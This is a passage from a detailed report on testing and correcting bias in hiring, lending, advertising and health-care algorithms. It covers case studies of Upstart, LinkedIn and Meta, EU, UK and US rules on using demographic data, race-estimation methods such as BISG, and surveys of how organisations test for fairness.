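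The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any single variable in the model was a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age, so a lender that tested only for proxies would have missed the lower approval rate for Black applicants. The comparison of approval rates did not adjust for creditworthiness. The gap alone therefore did not establish unlawful discrimination, but under the monitor's method it was reason enough to look for a less discriminatory model.

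Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and started using graduates' average income. It adjusted those incomes so that the colleges it classed as minority-serving had the same average as the rest. A minority-serving college whose graduates earned 10% more than the average for such colleges then counted the same as a college in the other group whose graduates earned 10% more than that group's average. During the monitoring, Upstart also agreed to search for alternative models whenever a group's impact ratio for approvals fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule.

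The dispute over when an alternative is accurate enough depended on which margin of error to use. In the invented example from the search for a less discriminatory alternative, the baseline had an AUC of 0.780 and Model 2 had 0.773. If the margin of error on the baseline is 0.02 either way, its true AUC could be anywhere from 0.760 to 0.800. Model 2 falls inside that range, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly, which has a smaller margin of error, perhaps 0.004. The gap of 0.007 is then clearly real, and Upstart could reject Model 2.

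Relman Colfax replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. Its tests partly supported this, since one alternative model predicted defaults about as well as the original. But Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, and the company argued that the lenders and investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to accuracy.

Neither approach measures how much lost accuracy a lender can tolerate. Both margins of error would normally narrow as the test data grow, so a lender with enough records could use either to reject almost any alternative. The monitor's report describes a more practical rule that some lenders use, which sets the limit at the loss they already tolerate in ageing models. A lender that keeps using a model until its performance has dropped by 5% can accept the same drop in exchange for a smaller disparity.

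Upstart said its new search method, based on adversarial debiasing, could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not check this claim. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use the method mainly when the impact ratio was below 0.80, rather than 0.90. More than three years of work produced better testing procedures, but the monitoring ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved. The final report does not give approval rates for Black applicants before and after the changes, so there is no public measurement of whether the gap in loans narrowed.

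The monitor had warned that even an elaborate testing programme risks becoming "window-dressing" if a lender accepts only alternatives that perform exactly as well as the original. It asked regulators for guidance on the standard, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its lending rules and now looks unlikely to provide that guidance.

### LinkedIn's randomised test

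LinkedIn ran the strongest live experiment, on the ranked lists of candidates that recruiters get when they search the site. It wanted the top of each list to have about the same mix of men and women as everyone who matched the search. For three weeks in 2018, it showed a corrected ranking to a random half of the hundreds of thousands of recruiters in the test and the ordinary ranking to the rest.

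The software corrects the ranking after the model has scored everyone. If a group makes up a share p of the people who match, the first k places must contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. If 30% of the matches are women, the first 10 places must include 3 women and the first 25 must include 7 or 8. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the software puts that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate next.

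LinkedIn reported that 95% of searches gave representative results with the correction, compared with 33% without it. It also calculated a measure called skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the first k places / group's share of all matches)

A skew of 0 means that a group is represented in exact proportion, and a negative skew means that it is under-represented. For the worse-represented sex in the first 100 places, the average skew improved from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of its proportionate share to about 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the new ranking to all recruiters.

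Random assignment makes it very likely that the correction changed who appeared on recruiters' screens. But LinkedIn evaluated its own product, and it reported total messages without saying how many went to women. The experiment did not show whether the correction changed whom recruiters contacted or hired.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, examined LinkedIn's ranking between December 2024 and May 2025 without the company's permission. They collected results for about 26,000 people in 78 searches and inferred each person's sex mostly from their first name. They concentrated on searches where they could see nearly the whole list of matches. In almost all of those searches, women were under-represented in the first 25 places, and the gap had largely disappeared by about the hundredth place. In the 12 searches with the most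 complete lists, the skew on each of the first four pages was significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

Some skew near the top is unavoidable. If 30% of candidates are women, the closest 25 places can come to exact proportion is 8 women and 17 men, which gives men a skew of −0.029. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the best attainable value at each point in the list and still found women well below LinkedIn's figure. When they repeated searches over five days, women dropped out of the first 25 and the first 50 places about seven percentage points more often than men.

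The audit's twelve searches are a tiny sample, and they may not resemble what recruiters type, because a language model drafted them from job adverts and the researchers refined them by hand. The researchers also had to use a cheaper version of the product that hides people outside the user's extended network. Errors in guessing sex from names probably matter less, since the guesses agreed with manual checks 95% of the time. The pattern suggests that LinkedIn still corrects its rankings in some way but does so less well at the top, where recruiters look first. LinkedIn had reported good results for the first 25 and 50 places too, so either the ranking has changed since 2018 or these searches are unusual, and an outside audit cannot determine which.

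### Meta's housing adverts

Behzad and colleagues recount earlier research in which Facebook showed identical job adverts disproportionately to certain groups, even when the advertisers had not asked for this. The US Justice Department sued Meta over a similar problem with housing adverts. In the June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to correct this by building what it called the Variance Reduction System.

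Once enough people have seen a housing advert, the system estimates the mix of that audience by sex and race and compares it with the mix of everyone eligible to see the advert. It then adjusts Meta's bids for showing the advert to bring the two mixes closer together. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but only 38% of the views, the variance is 12%. Targets announced by the Justice Department in January 2023 required Meta to reduce the variance to 10% or less by the end of that year for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex and 81% by estimated race. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, was to check compliance, and the agreement was due to run until June 2026.

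This is the only case here in which a company had to reach a numerical target under court supervision. The target counted views of adverts, not people, so 50 views could be 50 women seeing an advert once or 10 women seeing it five times. In an outside test with real adverts, published in 2025, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues found that the system reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer people, which is a form of levelling down. Neither the target nor the test covered who rented or bought a home.

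### Why a smaller gap in scores may not reach hires, loans or care

A score is usually one step in a longer process, and the impact ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the invented employer interviews 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 80 of 400 from group B, a ratio of 0.67. Its interviewers then offer jobs to one in six interviewees from group A and one in eight from group B, a ratio of 0.75. Group A receives 30 offers and group B receives 10, so the overall ratio is 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5.

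The employer corrects its scoring model and interviews 26% of each group, which is 156 people from group A and 104 from group B. If the interviewers behave as before, they make 26 offers to group A and 13 to group B. The overall ratio rises to 0.75, still below four-fifths, although the model's own ratio is now 1.

Even that gain assumes that the 24 extra people from group B do as well at interview as the others, but a correction mostly changes decisions about borderline candidates. If the interviewers would have hired none of the 24 people who lost an interview and none of the 24 who gained one, they still make 30 and 10 offers, and the ratio for hires stays at 0.5.

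The health-care study shows how much the later steps can matter. Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions after seeing patients' scores and records. Although 3% of patients scored high enough to be identified automatically, 1.3% of patients enrolled, so more than half of that top group never joined. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the Black share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, so the doctors had corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. But doctors who had largely followed the old score might not follow a new one as closely, and a place in the programme improves a patient's health only if the programme works.

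Relman Colfax pointed out that lenders often aim their marketing at people who are likely to qualify, which can screen out disadvantaged groups before they apply and are scored. Interest rates also affect who borrows, because approved applicants may turn down a loan with a high rate. The monitor found some differences in Upstart's interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, though all were too small to trigger a search for alternatives.

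A correction that works at first may not last. Behzad and colleagues cite research showing that models can become less fair as they evolve, even if they met a fairness requirement at the start. An organisation has to keep recalculating the ratio for hires, loans or enrolments after a correction to notice this. The evaluations of the health-care algorithm, Upstart, LinkedIn and Meta don't include these later ratios.

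## The demographic data that audits and tests need

An employer can calculate an impact ratio only if it knows, or can estimate, which group each applicant belongs to, and most corrections have the same requirement. Suppose the invented employer with 1,000 applicants had never recorded group membership. It would know that it interviewed 260 people, or 26%, but not whether the rates were 30% for group A and 20% for group B, or 26% for both.

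Data protection rules push organisations to hold less demographic data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires them to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete it once they no longer need it. Holding less data also limits the damage from a leak. The European developers Klymenko and colleagues interviewed named data management, including the storage of training data, among their main privacy concerns.

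A firm that deletes data on its applicants' sex and ethnicity would expose less personal information in a leak, but it can no longer check whether it discriminates. Even trials of blinding depend on identifying data. In Helsinki's pilot, the city hid applicants' names from managers, but researchers could still see which names sounded foreign. Without that information, they could not have known that the pilot had closed the interview gap.

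### Special categories under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Comparing ethnic groups, or disabled with non-disabled applicants, is much harder to do lawfully.

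Inferring special-category data instead of asking for it does not avoid the prohibition on using it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name, was special-category data. An employer that estimates ethnicity from surnames to compare ethnic groups is very probably using special-category data too.

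One exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely, and European regulators doubt that they usually can when their job depends on the organisation asking for it. Another covers processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it, and national laws on this differ.

### The EU's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act provided such a law in 2024. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system or has one developed. The exception did not cover employers that only used such software ("deployers" in the Act) or developers of systems not classed as high-risk.

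Article 10(5) no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. It could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
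3. It gives access only to authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality, and documents that access.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see the data.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
6. It records why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Providers of high-risk systems can use the exception to carry out the bias checks that the Act will require. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, can use it only where bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

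The European Commission proposed the broader exception in November 2025. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities named it among their main concerns about the proposal, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The member states then restored the requirement that the use of sensitive data be strictly necessary, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The final text kept that requirement.

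According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a developer may use ethnicity data to test a hiring model, but the AI Act does not require testing.

Article 4a is better suited to a developer testing and repairing one model than to regular auditing. Its ban on access by other parties could stop an outside auditor from seeing the data, unless regulators treat an auditor working on the firm's instructions as part of the firm. A firm that has to delete the data after correcting a model may need to collect them again for next year's audit. The exception covers only AI, so an employer whose recruiters read applications themselves needs another legal ground for the same comparison.

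A separate proposal to amend the GDPR would not solve these problems. It would add an exception for special-category data in the development and operation of AI (the wording is reproduced by the Council of European Dentists, CED 2026), but organisations would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data. According to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exception is for organisations that end up with some sensitive data without aiming to process any. It would therefore not cover organisations that record ethnicity in order to compare groups.

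The Commission also wanted to take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR's scope, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The member states refused to change the definition of personal data in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and negotiations on a final text cannot start before then. For now, coded applications with ethnicity attached remain special-category data for an employer that holds the key to the codes.

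### The rules in the UK and in American lending

UK law has a more direct exception. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor whether different groups get equal opportunities or treatment. The exception covers decisions by people as well as by software. An organisation may not rely on it to make decisions about individuals, or where the processing is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and must stop using a person's data if they ask in writing. An employer can therefore audit its outcomes, but it probably cannot look up each applicant's ethnicity to decide which threshold to apply.

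The US has no general equivalent of Article 9, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception to this form of blinding. Federal rules require mortgage lenders to ask about race, ethnicity and sex, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires them to report and publish data on individual loans. Black and colleagues note that regulators and plaintiffs can use these data to identify discriminatory patterns.

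Analysts can therefore compare mortgage approvals by race directly but usually have to estimate race for car loans and credit cards. A lender may ask applicants their race for a voluntary self-test of its compliance, provided it tells them that they need not answer. Lenders still have a legal reason to test for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026, but Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the Act itself to prohibit it.

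### Asking people directly

The simplest way to obtain the data is to ask applicants on a voluntary form that recruiters never see. People can report their own ethnicity more accurately than software can infer it, and the form can explain how the answers will be used. But many people don't answer. In the pymetrics data, race was unknown for about 60% of applicants.

Missing answers can hide a disparity as well as shrink the sample. Suppose the employer interviews 30% of group A and 20% of group B (80 of 400 applicants), so the true ratio is 0.67. Half of group B fill in the form. They are the more confident candidates, and 50 of them get an interview, compared with 30 of the 200 who leave it blank. If everyone in group A answers, the employer measures interview rates of 25% for group B and 30% for group A, a ratio of 0.83, and believes it has met the four-fifths mark.

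Some applicants leave the demographic form blank because they suspect the answer will count against them. An employer can reduce that fear by keeping the form separate from the application and publishing what it finds, but it cannot force people to answer truthfully. The answers could also leak and reveal people's ethnicity.

### Estimating race from surname and address

When lenders and regulators in the US can't ask, they often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health-care data. It combines two kinds of census figures, on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and on where the members of each racial group live. For a person with surname s who lives in neighbourhood g, the probability of belonging to group r is

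P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

where the sum runs over all groups. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's members nationwide who live in that neighbourhood. Here is a calculation with invented figures:

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Group members living in the neighbourhood, per million | Product | Estimated probability |
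|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 30 | 12.0 | 77.4% |
| White | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 16.1% |
| Other | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 6.5% |

Based on surname alone, this person is more likely to be white than Black, but adding the address reverses that. If they moved to a neighbourhood where the three figures were 2, 10 and 5 per million, the estimated probability of being Black would fall to about 13%, although their race would not have changed.

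The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true. It also works poorly for people whose surname and address are both common among several groups, such as Black Americans with English surnames in mixed neighbourhoods. And it requires suitable census data, which France lacks because its census does not ask about ethnicity.

An analyst can turn the probabilities into selection rates in two ways, and each has its own error. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, half from group A and half from group B. Half of the applicants live in the east of a city and half in the west. Group B makes up 80% of applicants from the east and 20% of those from the west, and the analyst knows each applicant's address but not their group.

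An analyst who knows only where applicants live can estimate each group's interview rate by counting people fractionally. If group B makes up 80% of the 500 applicants from the east and 20% of the 500 from the west, each eastern applicant counts as 0.8 of a group B member and each western applicant as 0.2. A prejudiced recruiter might interview 30% of group A and 20% of group B, wherever they live, which is a ratio of 0.67. That makes 110 interviews in the east and 140 in the west. The analyst would attribute 116 of them to group B and 134 to group A, when the real numbers are 100 and 150. The estimated ratio is 0.87, so the recruiter appears to meet the four-fifths mark. The estimate is wrong because the method relies on the assumption that people with the same address have the same chances whatever their group.

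The other way is to use a cut-off and count everyone from the east as a member of group B. Suppose software interviews 20% of applicants from the east and 30% from the west, regardless of group. The true rates are 22% for group B and 28% for group A, a ratio of 0.79. The cut-off gives 20% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67, which exaggerates the disparity. Fractional counting would give the true rates in this case.

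Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues found in 2019 that, in real mortgage data, cut-offs generally exaggerated racial disparities, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off chosen, while fractional counting tended to understate them. An analyst who doesn't know whether prejudice or a rule about addresses caused a disparity can't tell which estimate is more accurate, so it is sensible to report both.

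In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department relied on BISG estimates in a case about interest rates on car loans, and the lender, Ally, agreed to pay $98 million. Lenders objected that the method misclassified many borrowers. BISG is much more defensible for comparing large groups than for deciding whether a particular borrower is Black and is owed money.

### Vendors that guess

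In November 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published the results of its audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Some of the tools inferred candidates' sex and ethnicity from their applications, or from their names alone, instead of asking. The ICO concluded that these inferences were not accurate enough to monitor bias and therefore did not comply with data protection law. Vendors had often made them without a lawful basis and without candidates' knowledge.

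The audits also found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and tools that collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Such filtering is a second danger of inference, because a vendor that guesses each candidate's ethnicity for an audit creates a label that could also be used in a search filter. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

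The ICO's criticism of accuracy applies more to ethnicity than to sex. In the outside audit of LinkedIn, guesses of sex from first names agreed with manual checks 95% of the time. But many Black Caribbean people in Britain have names that are equally common among white British people. Software that relies on names would count them as white, so a tool that treated them badly could still have a good ratio.

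Regulators disagree about whether organisations may infer demographic data. Inference is standard practice in American lending, but New York's rules forbid it in bias audits and the ICO considers it unlawful for monitoring recruitment tools. They differ partly because employers can ask applicants for the data, while American car lenders usually cannot.

### Keeping the labels with someone else

An organisation can compare outcomes by group without holding the demographic data itself. Applicants tell a trusted third party, such as a university or statistics office, which group they belong to. The employer sends the third party a coded list of applicants that marks who got an interview. The third party matches the two lists and returns only the interview rate for each group, for example 30% for one and 20% for another.

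Even rates can reveal a person's group if the employer can request them repeatedly. If it learns that group B has 400 applicants, then asks again with one applicant left out and the total falls to 399, it knows that applicant is in group B. The third party can guard against this by refusing overlapping requests, withholding figures for small groups or adding random noise, as in differential privacy, but all of these make the results less precise.

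Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the third party. In 2016, Boston employers with more than 110,000 employees between them combined their pay data by sex and race using software from Boston University. Each employer disguised its figures with random numbers, which the software removed only from the combined totals, so neither the university nor the other employers saw any one firm's pay. The project measured the pay gap across the city, but applicants and regulators could not use the results to identify which employer was responsible.

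Airbnb, the home-rental company, used a related approach in Project Lighthouse, which it launched in the US in 2020 with the civil-rights organisation Color Of Change. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky had reported in a field experiment that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively Black names than otherwise identical guests with white names. Airbnb did not know its guests' race, so it decided to measure perceived race, meaning the race a host would probably assume from a guest's photograph and first name, because hosts react to what they perceive.

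The measurement splits the information between two organisations. An outside contractor sees photographs and first names, without the booking results, and labels each guest's perceived race. Airbnb coarsens each guest's counts of accepted and rejected requests until several guests share every combination, a technique called k-anonymity. It then receives the labels attached to the coarsened counts, without names, photographs or account details. Airbnb also ensures that guests who share a combination do not all have the same label, since otherwise it could infer the label from the counts. It can then compare groups but cannot look up a particular guest's label.

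Airbnb's own figures for 2021 put the booking success rate at 94.1% for guests perceived as white and 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. The second rate is 97% of the first, far above the four-fifths threshold, but guests perceived as Black failed to get a booking nearly one and a half times as often (8.6% against 5.9%). The figures do not show how much of the gap was due to hosts' prejudice.

The method needs a very large number of users, because an employer with 40 applicants could not make its results coarse enough to protect anyone and still learn something from them. In Europe, the method would also face legal obstacles, because the contractor labels people by race without asking them, and organisations that rely on Article 4a may not share the resulting data with another party.

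### When anonymisation rules out testing

Since 2018 Airbnb has also hidden guests' photographs from hosts until a host accepts a booking, while continuing to measure the results. Blinding and measurement are compatible because blinding limits what the decision-maker sees during the decision, and other people can measure the results afterwards. An employer loses the ability to compare outcomes only if it prevents everyone from linking them to groups.

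| What the employer holds | Can recruiters decide without seeing group? | Can the employer compare outcomes by group? |
|---|---|---|
| No group data | Yes | Only by estimating |
| Totals for each group, with individual records deleted | Yes | Only in the comparisons it has already made |
| Group labels in a separate coded file | Yes | Yes |
| Group labels on each application | No | Yes |

An employer can keep only totals, which are anonymous if they are large enough, but it must choose the right ones before it deletes the records. In the earlier example of warehouse and office jobs, the pooled totals gave a ratio of 1, while the office jobs had a ratio of 0.5. An employer that had kept only the pooled totals could not discover the ratio for office jobs. It would need totals by group for each job and each stage of selection.

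Some tests, such as swapping the names on invented CVs, avoid the conflict because they need no group data about real applicants. But a name swap does not detect any penalty for career gaps, so it cannot replace a comparison of real outcomes.

Most corrections to a model are compatible with blinding, because developers need demographic labels only for training or test data. The exception is setting a separate threshold for each group, which requires the firm to know each applicant's group when it decides.

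Keeping demographic data in a separate file works only if the people who make decisions cannot open it. Many American banks keep demographic estimates away from the staff who build their models, and an employer could give its file to an equality officer who takes no part in hiring. In a firm where one HR manager both reads the applications and runs the audit, an outside body would have to hold the data.

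## Which practices organisations use and why

Organisations seem to protect privacy more often than they test for discrimination, though one survey's comparison exaggerates the gap. The evidence comes from surveys and interviews with people who develop AI or manage software products, so it is little help in estimating how many employers hide applicants' names from recruiters.

### A comparison that mixes two questions

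Between October and December 2024, Malik, Bano and Zowghi of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, surveyed 61 people who worked on AI. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), they reported that organisations used data anonymisation (62%) more than bias audits (41%) or algorithmic fairness testing (15%), and concluded that organisations favour compliance over building fairness into their systems.

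The 15% does not belong beside the other two figures, because it comes from a different question. Respondents could tick several answers to each:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How does your organisation ensure that training datasets are diverse and inclusive? | Anonymisation and other privacy techniques | 62% |
| | Drawing data from a wide range of people | 54% |
| | Bias audits and fairness assessments of datasets | 41% |
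| | Regular updates | 31% |
| | Synthetic data | 20% |
| How do you identify and reduce bias in data? | Balancing, reweighting or removing data | 67% |
| | Algorithmic bias testing, such as fairness measures or results by subgroup | 39% |
| | Statistical tests | 33% |
| | Counterfactual or perturbation tests | 15% |

The 15% therefore covers only respondents who change a detail in an input and compare the results. Comparing a model's results between groups is also fairness testing, and 39% said they did that. The published figures do not include the share of respondents who used at least one of the three kinds of test, but it is between 39% and 87%. The most common answer to either question was adjusting the data, a form of correction.

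Anonymisation is also an odd answer to a question about diverse datasets, since removing names does not make a dataset more diverse. Respondents probably chose it because it was on the list and their organisations did it for privacy reasons. The 62% refers to anonymisation for privacy, so it doesn't show how common blinding is.

The 41% figure is similarly limited because it refers to audits of training data, whereas a bias audit usually examines a system's outcomes. When Malik and colleagues asked how organisations evaluated whole AI systems for inclusiveness, 51% of respondents chose ongoing monitoring, 23% external reviews and 21% regular audits, while 30% did not know.

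Malik and colleagues recruited their 61 respondents through professional networks, mailing lists and social media, so the sample was not random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. About half the respondents had worked in AI for one to five years, and some may have had the same employer. The questionnaire did not ask why organisations chose their methods, so the conclusion about compliance is the researchers' interpretation.

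Malik and colleagues also suggest that anonymisation makes bias harder to recognise. It does so when it removes the group labels needed for a comparison, but their survey is poor evidence for this because the relevant questionnaire answer was about insufficient knowledge or tools and did not mention anonymisation. A better-supported finding is that 49% named a lack of complete and accurate demographic data as an obstacle.

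### What product managers do

Product managers coordinate the people who build a product and decide what they should work on next. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in this line of work, mostly in the US, the UK and Canada, about their own use of generative AI. Everyone chose from a single list, so the answers are comparable:

| Practice | Share who had done it |
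|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% |
| Fairness or bias testing | 30.0% |
| Audits of generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system misbehave) | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

Respondents reported privacy measures more often than bias testing, by 17 percentage points, which is too large a gap to put down to chance. The audits in this list may not have covered bias, since an auditor can also check a tool for errors or security faults. Respondents reported their own actions, so a manager whose colleagues ran the bias tests may not have ticked that answer. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, and about a quarter worked in product marketing.

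Other studies have similar findings on privacy but less consistent ones on fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Four of these studies compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy came first in all four, while fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two.

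According to the review, fairness testing has also become more established. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness. Those who had were often responding to bad publicity or following a personal interest, and some found biases by accident. Studies published since 2023 more often describe regular procedures, dedicated staff and ready-made software for measuring bias. Some of this shift may reflect which people researchers interviewed, because those with a testing procedure are probably more willing to be interviewed.

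Not every company tests for fairness systematically. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* is based on interviews in mid-2024 with 22 employees of a large South American software company. They worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and a sign-language translator, and still largely improvised their fairness testing. They blamed poor data, lack of time, a shortage of suitable tools and gaps in their own knowledge.

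### Cost, authority and skills

Smith and colleagues class privacy protection as a low-resource action that individuals can take, and bias testing and audits as high-resource actions that need a team. For example, a product manager can keep customers' details out of a chatbot without asking anyone, but fairness testing takes data, staff time and usually a superior's approval, and it may delay the product.

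Their survey supports this distinction. They compared what respondents did with the conditions they reported at work, adjusting for industry and company size. Clear incentives were associated with more bias testing and audits, but not reliably with privacy protection. Committed leaders, written principles and a policy on generative AI were each associated with greater use of every practice.

Smith and colleagues write that some practices were up to fourteen times more likely under favourable conditions, but their figures are odds ratios, not ratios of probabilities. For example, if 20% of managers without a policy test for bias, their odds of testing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 4 would put the odds for managers with a policy at 1, meaning that 50% of them test, two and a half times the share without one. The figure of fourteen is for adversarial testing, which only about 43 respondents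 had done. The survey also can't show that policies cause testing, since companies that care about bias may be more likely to write policies and to run tests.

Smith and colleagues also interviewed 25 product managers in the US. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards that their leaders had set, although other employees often regard them as the people who decide whether a product goes ahead. One said that promotions depended on releasing products, so stopping a release was bad for a manager's career. Another trusted that colleagues in other departments had already checked the tools he used, an assumption that could leave bias untested if everyone shared it.

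Lack of money and staff is a common complaint across the field. In Deng and colleagues' review, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other development. Start-ups find this work harder than large technology companies do, because they have fewer people and are trying to survive.

Skills also influence the choice. More than 120 studies in the review report that practitioners lacked expertise or training, even when this work was their job. People who wanted to use fairness software often did not understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. In another, practitioners ran every measure the software offered, then picked some to justify the model. Blinding is probably attractive partly because deleting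 a column requires no statistics and looks like a solution to someone who has not heard of proxies.

The law has also given organisations more reason to protect privacy than to test for discrimination. According to the review, practitioners in the earlier studies worried about privacy mainly because of the GDPR and California's privacy act. Such laws regulate how an organisation handles personal data from the moment it collects them. Discrimination law forbids certain decisions but seldom requires an organisation to measure its outcomes, so a manager asking for a testing budget often cannot cite a legal requirement.

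### Why American lenders test their models

Lenders in the US are the main exception. They have been subject to laws against credit discrimination for about 50 years and have used scoring software for most of that time. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people, including staff at these lenders, regulators, vendors and people at firms outside these laws. All the interviewees at these lenders described a designated unit that monitored compliance with fair-lending law.

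The unit usually starts by rating each model by how directly it affects customers. Staff most closely examine models that approve loans or set interest rates. They check the variables for protected characteristics and proxies, then compare outcomes between groups using the impact ratio or similar measures. If the disparity exceeds their own threshold, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative.

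Lenders differ greatly in how thoroughly they search for fairer models. Most interviewees described removing one variable at a time, retraining the model and checking the disparity again, which they called "drop-one" analysis. A few described building thousands of models with different designs and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best one.

Drop-one analysis, which removes one variable at a time, can miss ways to reduce disparities when variables overlap. Suppose a lender's model uses both the value of an applicant's home and the average income in the neighbourhood, and both are proxies for race. If the lender removes either one, the model can rely more on the other, so the impact ratio may stay at 0.67. Removing both might raise it to 0.80, but drop-one analysis doesn't test pairs. A model with 100 variables has 100 possible single removals and 4,950 possible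 pairs. Several engineers told Black and colleagues that drop-one analysis no longer works for complex models.

Regular examinations by financial regulators were the strongest motive for all this work. These regulators can inspect a lender's offices and records whether or not they suspect discrimination, and can require it to fix weak controls. The EEOC, which enforces employment law, mostly waits for complaints. One bank's lawyer said the bank searched for alternative models more "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of fear of being sued. A vendor said nobody does this work out of kindness. Staff also used news of other lenders' settlements to persuade colleagues to raise standards.

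Examinations also limited lenders' testing. Lenders tested mostly for discrimination by race and sex, although the law also covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. After the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) indicated that lenders could estimate race from surnames and addresses, many did. Black and colleagues argue that this gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race, even where the law allowed it.

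These interviews are good evidence that supervision leads lenders to test for bias. Insurance offers a rough comparison. One interviewee familiar with that industry had seen no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would start only if the law required it. The study did not measure whether disparities in lending narrowed. It also left out smaller lenders and state regulators, and some interviewees may have described their employers too favourably.

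Not every supervised lender tested thoroughly. One lawyer said their bank often ran no statistical tests on standard models based on ordinary credit data, because it did not know what it would change. Regulators had never specified which tests to run or how much accuracy a lender should give up. Some lenders used that freedom to try more effective methods, while others did the minimum. One engineer said many lenders wanted "a credible performance" of searching for a better model, to satisfy the regulator.

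### Hiding the test results from the people who build the model

As a form of blinding, many lenders withhold both group data and disparity test results from the staff who build their models. The lenders fear that a modeller who knows applicants' race might use it, which would be disparate treatment.

Keeping modellers and fairness testers apart slows correction. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but not which disparity the testers had found, so they did not know what to change. The testers had to understand a complicated model they had not built. Another engineer tried and failed to persuade a lender to let the two teams talk during development, and gave this as one reason for leaving.

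Some lenders have found compromises. One gives modellers a tool that estimates a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could work out a good deal about the hidden data. Another lender has software search many model designs and uses group data only to compare the finished models. Its lawyers accepted this because no model used race as an input. Black and colleagues do not think the law rules out more direct methods, but a lender that thinks it does has a reason to prefer these weaker ones.

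### Who can refuse a fairer model

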